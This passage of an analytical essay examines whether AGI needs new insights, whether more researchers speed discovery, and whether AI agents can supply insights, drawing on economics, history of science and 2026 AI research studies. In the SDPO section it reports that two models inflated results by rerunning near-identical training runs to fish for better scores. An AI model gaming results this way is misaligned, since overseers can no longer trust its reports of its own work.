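Both could be right, since the 320 million bits might contain six ideas and an enormous number of small adjustments. There is no way to tell the ideas from the adjustments by looking at the genome.

### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that one very large discovery is still to come. He thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that developers compensate with huge amounts of computing and engineering. By his definition, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He expects language models will never do this, whatever their developers add to them.

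Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with 100 million repeating units of about six layers each. Evolution had little time to change the brain after humans and chimpanzees separated, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets. None of these has much to do with survival on the savannah, so evolution can't have prepared the brain for each of them. For readers who doubt this description of the cortex, Byrnes relies instead on the genome argument, that the algorithm of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small amount of DNA.

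Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a real cortex does. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm that people haven't found yet.

The cortex shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that AGI needs it. Newman points out that calculators and bulldozers are crude compared with anything evolution makes, yet they easily outperform people at tasks evolution didn't prepare them for. Language models might likewise reach AGI by a cruder route. Byrnes rejects this possibility but doesn't argue against it in his essay, saying only that the answer should become clear quite soon. The short distance from chimpanzees to humans is also ambiguous evidence, because it fits equally well with Hanson's view that several modest improvements made the difference.

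Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of the new kind could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. Once the approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same stretch takes millions of person-years. His estimate excludes the earlier research, when most of the missing insights would come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results.

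Byrnes concedes that such a valuable idea rarely stays undiscovered after decades of work and billions of dollars. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

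Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. The proof of November 2026 partly supports him, because it shows that an answer can exist and still be out of reach for a very long time. But AI helped produce it. Byrnes had expected language models to help find the new paradigm only in the way that Google or a programming library helps, and that comparison now looks too modest.

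### Abilities that arrived anyway

People who expect language models to reach AGI can point out that experts have often said some ability would require a new paradigm, and language models then acquired it within a year or two.

Mathematics is a good recent example. In his article on the 2025 survey, Brodsky writes that the weaknesses of language models are especially apparent in mathematics, and Rossi complains there that models capable of olympiad problems still fail at simple sums. In August 2025 Newman thought that models mostly solved very hard problems "the wrong way", either by knowing an obscure theorem or by grinding out a long answer. He described AI solving open problems as something that might happen one day, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 15 months later.

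Other gaps have closed less.

| Gap | Who named it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rossi | Largely closed |
| Long tasks and planning | Carmack, Hassabis | Partly closed: models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but do worse at messy real-world work |
| Continual learning and memory | Hendrycks and colleagues, Newman, Hassabis | Unsolved in April, according to Hassabis |
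| Original theories and inventions | Hassabis | Out of reach in April, according to Hassabis |

Continual learning is the gap that appears most often in these lists. Newman noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that AGI would arrive when AI could learn continually. In late August 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Sutskever's SSI was close to launching a product meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. Investors who had put $7 billion into the company were therefore still funding work on the problem. A few weeks later Brockman, Altman's colleague, said he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Either OpenAI had solved continual learning before SSI could launch its product, or Brockman no longer thought that AGI required it.

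Hassabis would not accept the mathematical results as proof that no insights are missing. He said in January that it doesn't matter how many existing problems AI solves, because AGI should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he has since proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. Hardly any skilled humans would meet this standard, and it may require insights that AGI in the ordinary sense does not.

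The argument from history also depends on what counts as a new paradigm. Someone who counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a landmark, as Alexander does, could say that mathematics needed a new idea and got one, while someone who sees them as the product of just another kind of training would say it needed none. Rossi could also claim support for her view, because a proof written with a neural network and verified by a symbolic program is close to the combination she recommended.

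Past successes are a biased guide to the gaps that remain, because scaling will tend to supply the easiest abilities first, and those left over are more likely than average to need something new. But skeptics who name a new gap whenever one closes, and never say what would change their minds, are no longer making a prediction. Byrnes says he would be proved wrong if language models founded and ran a billion-dollar company by themselves. The experiments with AI managers in a real café and shop are small steps towards such a test.

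### Methods and track record

None of these estimates comes with a method that someone else could follow to reach the same number. Carmack has the beginnings of one, because he compared the number of ideas the previous decade had needed with the distance left, but he judged that distance by feel. Hassabis lists five gaps and sees unpublished research, but he hasn't explained how he gets from five gaps to one or two ideas. Byrnes argues that at least one discovery remains, but his argument gives no upper limit.

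Some of the estimates are similar, but that is only weak evidence that they are right. Carmack complained of "groupthink" among the leading laboratories, which hire from the same pool of researchers and can reproduce one another's products within a couple of months. If their leaders all say "one or two", they may be repeating a shared impression.

The estimates also tend to suit the people who give them. Amodei's company spends heavily on scaling, while Sutskever and Carmack both raised money to look for new ideas. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that some of his peers were far too certain and might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. But his own estimate, split evenly between scaling and new ideas, also matches the work of his laboratory, which pursues both. People naturally start companies that pursue the approach they already believe in, whether scaling or research, so this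 pattern doesn't mean that anyone is being dishonest.

Nobody can check such a count until AGI arrives, and even then people would have to agree on what one insight is. The count should still go down as insights arrive. In early 2023 Carmack said a half-dozen were missing, and Alexander's list has one new landmark since then, the reasoning models of 2024. But Carmack had asked for memory, planning and a synthesis of three kinds of learning, and reasoning models supply at most part of that, so it isn't clear whether to subtract one, a fraction or nothing from his count.

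Carmack's dates will be easier to check. He gave a 60% chance of recognisably human-level AI by 2030 and about 95% by 2050. So far, only narrower claims about what language models can't do have been tested, and the one about mathematics was proved wrong in less than two years.

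## Whether more researchers bring insights sooner

In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) traces the belief that more people produce more ideas to William Petty, an English economist. Petty wrote in 1682 that one "ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among four million people than among 400. If he was right, the wait for AGI depends on both the number of missing insights and the number of people looking for them. But ten times as many researchers won't necessarily find them ten times as fast, because people repeat one another's work and the easy problems run out.

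### Jones's equation

Economists describe the relationship with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the ideas already found. The usual one goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and L is the number of researchers. θ is a constant for how productive research is overall.

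The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas a year. If λ is below 1, they produce fewer than twice as many, because some of them make the same discovery or follow the same dead end.

The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, each discovery makes the next one easier, as backpropagation did by giving researchers a way to train later kinds of network. A negative φ means that each discovery makes the next one harder, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch leaves fewer to find.

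If φ were 1, a fixed number of researchers would expand the stock of ideas by the same percentage every year. With any lower φ, past ideas don't help researchers enough to keep that percentage steady, so the number of researchers has to grow. For example, if φ is 0 and a fixed team adds ten ideas a year, the stock grows by 10% a year at 100 ideas but by only 5% at 200. Earlier growth models had in effect assumed a φ of 1, which implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster for ever. Jones changed the equation because the record of the industrialised countries contradicted that implication.

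Economists who apply the equation to AI usually measure A by algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given level of performance takes), not by a literal count of ideas. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) describes a version closer to a count, in which each idea is a rung on a ladder and every rung raises productivity by the same percentage. If each missing insight doubled efficiency, six of them would raise A 64-fold. Real insights vary widely in size, but the ladder is a useful simplification.

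### Duplication and the serial limit

If λ is 0.5, halving the wait for the next insight takes four times as many researchers, because the square root of four is two. Cutting the wait to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a more optimistic λ of 0.75. At that value, four times as many researchers would cut the wait by almost two-thirds.

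These figures cover only the time spent searching. Suppose AGI needs six serial insights. Each takes today's researchers four years to find and then two years to test, in training runs that extra people can't speed up. The total is 36 years. With λ at 0.5, four times as many researchers would cut the total to 24 years, 16 times as many to 18, and 100 times as many to a little over 14. Adding researchers could not cut it below 12, because the testing alone takes that long.

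A field could try to beat this limit by building on an idea before the tests are finished. If ten candidates look equally promising, ten groups could each assume that a different one works and start on the next problem. But working two steps ahead would take 100 groups, and three steps would take 1,000. Working ahead also fails if nobody can state the next problem until someone has solved the last one. Apart from working ahead, the only way to lower the limit is to make the tests faster.

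### Discoveries made more than once

The history of science suggests that many insights don't depend on one particular genius, so hiring more ordinary researchers could bring them sooner. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and several astronomers discovered sunspots at around the same time. Ogburn and Thomas thought that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the ingredients for it.

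Robert Merton, another sociologist, collected more cases with Elinor Barber. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he reported 264 discoveries made by more than one person, including 179 made by two people and 51 by three. He also went through about 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that other people had made too. Merton concluded that a genius does alone what a number of lesser scientists would otherwise have done between them. If so, a larger number of researchers can substitute for a genius, though they take longer.

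In AI, too, different researchers have made the same discovery independently. Paul Werbos described backpropagation for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, David Parker and Yann LeCun had each rediscovered it by 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. Self-attention appeared in several papers the year before the transformer.

But the same record is evidence of waste, because when three people make one discovery, two of them could have been working on something else. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. By chance, about 368 apples go unpicked, 184 are chosen by two people, and 61 are chosen by three. These figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three. Since Price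 could choose the number of apples, the real test is the ratio of pairs to triples, which is 3.0 in his model and 3.5 in Merton's data.

In the model, 1,000 pickers get 632 different apples between them, and 2,000 get 865. Doubling the workforce therefore yields only 37% more discoveries, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. Unlike the blindfolded pickers, scientists read one another's work, which reduces duplication, but they also crowd into fashionable problems, which increases it.

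In about a fifth of Merton's cases, all the discoverers got there within a year of one another, so losing any one of them would have delayed the discovery by a year at most. In about a third, the interval was ten years or more, and an extra researcher in the right place might have saved a decade. Lists like Merton's probably understate duplication, because people who learn that someone has beaten them often abandon the work without publishing it. But the lists also sometimes count two merely similar ideas as the same discovery, which overstates duplication.

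### Islands and fishing nets

Anthropologists have studied whether larger populations develop more complicated technology. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich modelled a society in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or inspiration. A larger population makes more copies, so its best copy is likely to be better. Below a certain size, the society loses skills faster than it improves them.

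Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians eventually gave up their ancestors' bone tools and fishing. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and it had a few thousand inhabitants. In his model, the improvement per generation rises with the logarithm of the population, so growing from 1,000 people to 10,000 increases it as much as growing from 10,000 to 100,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a similar logarithmic rule for modern research, as an alternative to Jones's equation.

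Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010) by comparing the fishing and shellfish-gathering equipment of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people and about five and a half times as many types of tool. At that rate, each doubling of the population adds roughly a quarter to the number of tool types.

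An experiment can rule out explanations that a comparison of ten islands can't. For *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues put people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Players built a virtual arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and could copy other group members' designs. Larger groups lost less of what they knew, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to retain both skills.

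Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed much of this research in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They objected that people in small societies learn mostly from parents and other relatives. A child who copies her mother gains nothing from an expert on the far side of the island, so population size matters much less than in Henrich's model. They also cited studies of hunter-gatherers in which the riskiness of the environment predicted the complexity of tools, but population size did not.

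Scientists fit Henrich's assumptions better than Tasmanians did, since anyone can read the best paper in the field. But scientists write their discoveries down, so they hardly need a large population to remember them. The part of the effect in these studies that comes from larger groups forgetting less therefore has little bearing on AI.

In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd found that groups were better at combining discoveries when their members could see only some of one another's work. Members of fully connected groups copied one another and quickly settled on the same approach. If Carmack is right that there is groupthink among the leading laboratories, another thousand people hired into those few companies might produce fewer insights than a hundred people working elsewhere on something different.

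### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence against relying on more researchers comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper divides a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, estimated from research spending and the wages of highly educated workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

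The US economy as a whole did worse. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by about 5.2% a year, while productivity grew by 1.4%. If λ is 1, these figures imply a φ of about −2, which means that past discoveries make new ones much harder. For chips, Jones gives figures that imply a φ of about 0.8, which means that past discoveries made new ones easier, but not quite enough to keep up the pace of progress without hiring more researchers.

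*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) showed that economy-wide data cannot separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems, because research effort and productivity both rose so steadily. For that purpose, 67 years of figures carry about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out a λ of zero, at which more researchers would make no difference. Few people believe λ is zero, but evidence against it would have to come from other sources.

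Erdil and colleagues found better evidence in Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They compared its efficiency across 255 dates with the number of test games developers were running to try out changes. Their best estimate of λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, doubling the speed of progress takes almost six times as much testing. The estimate is close to the 0.45 from Price's apples, although it is based on tests rather than people. It also shares a weakness with most such estimates. Developers may test more when they expect to find improvements, in which case progress partly causes the effort.

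Stockfish also shows how uneven progress can be. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Someone extrapolating from years of ordinary tweaks would not have predicted that jump.

In the long run, the two exponents combine into a single number, λ/(1−φ), often called the return to research. If the return is 1, permanently doubling the workforce eventually makes A twice what it would otherwise have been.

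| Field | Return to research | Eventual effect on A of doubling the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.32 | × 1.2 |
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.82 | × 1.8 |
| Linear programming (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | × 2.1 |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | × 2.7 |
| Computer chips (Jones) | about 5 | × 32 |

The most pessimistic figure in this table, for the whole economy, is probably the least relevant, because AI is more like software and chips. But the entries for linear programming and computer vision each rest on a single long-run trend, so their ranges are wide.

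### Crowded fields

A field can also become so large that its researchers miss its best ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many. The AI branch of computer science was one of the ten largest.

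The most-cited papers change less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject and compared each year's ranking with the next year's. The correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

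Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors present even original ideas as additions to famous work. When new ideas arrive too fast, they also compete for attention, and none spreads through the whole field.

They also measured disruption, counting a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. In fields that publish 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers are disruptive, compared with 13% in the largest fields. The share of papers that are highly disruptive falls from 8.8% to 0.6%.

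Larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers in total, despite their lower percentages. A field with 1,000 papers a year at 8.8% produces 88 of them, while one with 100,000 at 0.6% produces 600. A hundred times as many papers therefore yields about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.42, close to the estimates from apples and chess. The first tenfold increase in papers raises the number from 88 to 360, but the second raises it only to 600.

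Size may not be the cause. In the *Supplementary Information* to their paper, Chu and Evans consider whether a young field explores until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more people. If so, growth would result from a settled canon. In their analysis, the number of papers still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out.

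The transformer shows that a large field can still change direction quickly. This fits their finding that papers that reach the top of a large field usually get there within a year, while those in a small field take about nine years. Ideas that need time to win people over are at risk, including any that look mediocre until someone tries them at scale. AI has some protection, because a method that raises test scores is hard to ignore even if nobody has read the paper, but somebody still has to decide which methods deserve an expensive test.

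### Whether the gaps between advances stay constant

Alexander claims in his Astral Codex Ten essay that growth in a field keeps the gaps between advances about constant. Jones's equation gives this result if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate and each insight raises efficiency by the same percentage. The length of the gap then depends on the field's growth rate, not its size.

Suppose that each insight doubles efficiency, the return to research is 1, and λ and φ are both 0.5. If the number of researchers doubles every three years, an insight arrives every three years, and six take 18 years. If the field stops growing today, the next insight takes about 3.6 years and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before, so six take about 61 years. A single burst of hiring brings the next few insights forward, but the gaps between insights stay short only if the field keeps growing.

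The history of chips fits Alexander's claim very well, since progress stayed almost perfectly steady while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. His own list of AI landmarks fits less well, because the gaps after 1967 shrink from 43 years to seven, five and then two. This might mean that the field's growth has more than offset the rising difficulty of its problems, but it might equally mean that people remember smaller advances when they are recent.

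*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares decades of US data on computing and on people in relevant occupations with AI papers, patents and benchmark results, rather than using hand-picked landmarks. Most measures grew at a roughly constant percentage over long periods, and even the "AI winters", when funding dried up, don't stand out. This supports Alexander. But papers and patents doubled only every ten years, while computing power doubled every two. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the difference by giving computing a weight of about 20% in research, with people making up the rest. They based that weight on the share of spending that goes on wages, so people's contribution is an assumption that their data don't independently confirm.

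The number of AI researchers is surprisingly hard to pin down.

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications worldwide | about 102,000 in 2013, 242,000 in 2023 | 8 years |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | about 3,200 in 2017, over 21,000 in 2025 | 3 years |
| Staff at leading AI laboratories | two to three times a year, 2023–2025 | 8 to 12 months |

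The publication counts come from Stanford's AI Index for 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the number of publications was still rising in 2025. The staff figures come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. None of these figures counts researchers. The staff figures include people who sell software, and a professor who moves to OpenAI adds to a laboratory's headcount without adding anyone to the field. Newcomers may also be less able than existing researchers, although high salaries could attract more able ones.

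The estimated return to research depends heavily on how research effort is measured. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, the return is about 13 by the publication count, five by conference submissions and one by laboratory staff. The figure of 13 is far above any in the earlier table, so something other than the number of authors must explain much of the progress.

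The obvious candidate is computing. The chips available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute on experiments rather than final training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Whitfill that people account for about 67% of research effort at OpenAI and that the return to the combined effort is about 0.95. On those figures, efficiency would grow about 2.8-fold a year if staff and chips both tripled, twofold if only staff did, and 1.4-fold if only chips did.

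This calculation assumes that people can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A researcher with no chips can still do theory, but she can't test whether an idea works in a large model. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. If people can hardly replace chips at all, more researchers will bring insights sooner only if their employers also buy them more computing power.

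Alexander's claim may therefore be true of the past but not of the future. If AI has advanced because the worldwide field has grown slowly, that growth could continue for some time, since many countries have room to catch up. Switzerland and Singapore have about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, while Italy has 22, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. But if progress has depended on laboratories that triple their staff, it can't continue for long with human staff alone. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled every year would employ almost everyone on Earth after 13 years.

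Alexander expects AI systems to join the search before then. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a laboratory could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, whereas the chip industry took decades to increase its number of human researchers 18-fold.

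## Whether AI agents can supply the missing insights

An AI company can enlarge its research staff by running more copies of a program. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the workforce of such a company with a simple equation:

L = H + AK/c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute the company has for running AI, A is the quality of its algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher would need if A were 1. The equation assumes that one copy of the AI can do everything a human researcher can. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people and has enough chips to run 20,000 copies. If it doubles its chips, it can run 40,000. If it then finds an idea that halves the compute each copy needs, it can run 80,000. A human population can't grow like this, because a child takes more than 20 years to become a researcher.

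But copies of one model resemble each other far more than people do. In Price's model of blindfolded apple pickers, 1,000 people get 632 different apples. If the pickers were copies that together had only 100 different ways of reaching, they would get about 95. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that in AI safety research, agents that share training data and weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) will tend to share mistakes too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Human researchers also share biases, though to a lesser degree.

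Agents also need chips to test their ideas. Running the agents uses chips from the same supply, so a company that adds agents without buying more chips has fewer left for experiments.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best evidence that large numbers of agents can solve very hard problems comes from mathematics, which doesn't require experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

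OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found the proof. On 1 September, researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to solve a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

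If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in about 440 working years. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). So a company can now pay for centuries of work on a single problem and get it done within a week.

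The origin of the main idea is less clear. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. It admits that a rumour about two solved prize problems prompted the project, and it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

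The two proofs about the Euler equations are quite different and prove different results. But according to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof for the full Navier–Stokes problem used a method similar to the pair's. If the method leaked, people supplied the insight and the agents did the enormous job of completing the proof. Otherwise, this is another case for Merton's list of discoveries that several people made independently. Even a rumour with no mathematics in it would have helped, because it suggested that the problems could now be solved.

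The proof contains a real idea: a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape, in which several quantities grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Nobody could have found this by working through a list of candidates, but the search was still very wide. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, encouraged them to try different approaches, and later used another AI system to pass the best results between groups. This is close to the arrangement that worked best in Derex and Boyd's experiment, where people could see only some of one another's work. It may also have partly made up for the copies being so similar.

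The result is therefore good evidence that agents can find new ideas when a problem has an exact statement and a reliable test of success. The problems in AI that still need an insight usually have neither. For example, "find a way for a model to keep learning on the job" could mean many things, and testing a promising answer might take months of training runs.

### When agents have a score to improve

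Researchers can make AI research more like mathematics by giving agents a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) did this for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on public benchmarks, and tried again. They found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable.

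On deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because their figure is for a method they had improved through repeated testing, while the human figure is an average over proposed ideas. It shows that an agent with a test to run can beat a person's first suggestion, which matters because agents can run tests all night. The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on, so they were not specific to one small model.

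In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. After 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97% of the performance that the strong model would have gained from training on correct answers. The work cost about $18,000.

Agents can also make progress on such tasks without very original ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked several models to speed up the training of a small language model and gave them no internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques in the winning runs all resembled published ones.

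Combining published ideas can produce an important insight. Nearly all the parts of the transformer had appeared in print before Vaswani and colleagues combined them. If some of the missing insights are combinations of this kind, agents that are good at testing combinations may find them. They would be less help with an insight that needs a part nobody has thought of.

### Rediscovering a recent invention

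In October 2026 Epoch AI tried to measure invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing method by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) did. In SDPO, a recent technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye looked for models that had never seen the SDPO paper, and chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

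Neither technique came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of that gain, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains that came from outside the task's rules. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

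Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Inflated reports undermine one advantage of having many agents. If 10,000 agents each report a promising idea and most of the reports are misleading, people must spend their time working out which ones to believe. In the Navier–Stokes case, Lean was used for this checking.

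Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Owen and Bye could also test what happens when a model already has the insight. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but it did not match the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. A laboratory that relied on such agents could miss an insight they already knew.

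The test covers only one technique, SDPO, which Owen and Bye chose after it had succeeded. Most human projects fail to produce anything as good, so an agent could fall short of SDPO and still be as inventive as an average researcher. A fairer comparison would give the same task and chips to a group of people who had not read the paper.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score altogether. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer them. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that reads tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers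 who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS.

They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre", and the other complained that the agent had concluded that no such signal could work after trying a few without success.

The agents' first ideas were fairly good. Both reviewers noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early ones, and both praised the literature reviews. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem they met. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck.

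The two agents failed at deciding what to do with the ideas. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both rejected their most ambitious hypotheses based on small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. A second run of one of the projects, using GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Claude, had nearly all the same problems.

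This looks a lot like Fable 5.1's failure with SDPO. In both studies, an agent abandoned a reasonable idea too early. More copies might help if somebody made each of them persist with a different hypothesis. But whoever did this would need to know which hypotheses deserved persistence, which is a large part of being a good researcher. The AI reviewers could perhaps do it, since they spotted many of the same flaws as the human experts. But neither paper deserved acceptance, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether those reviewers have good judgement or simply reject everything.

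Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. But the results were bad enough that neither problem is likely to have changed the verdict. A bigger uncertainty is whether AI companies need much research of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how far progress at the frontier depends on open-ended questions rather than steady improvement on well-defined measures. If steady improvement is enough to reach AGI, agents can already do a lot of the work.

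The models in both studies were also weaker than the best models that existed by the autumn. OpenAI describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published a test of how well that more capable model does AI research.

### What has happened inside Anthropic

The clearest sign that agents already speed up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

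METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

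Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR had little reason to exaggerate, and the result surprised people who knew the subject well. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

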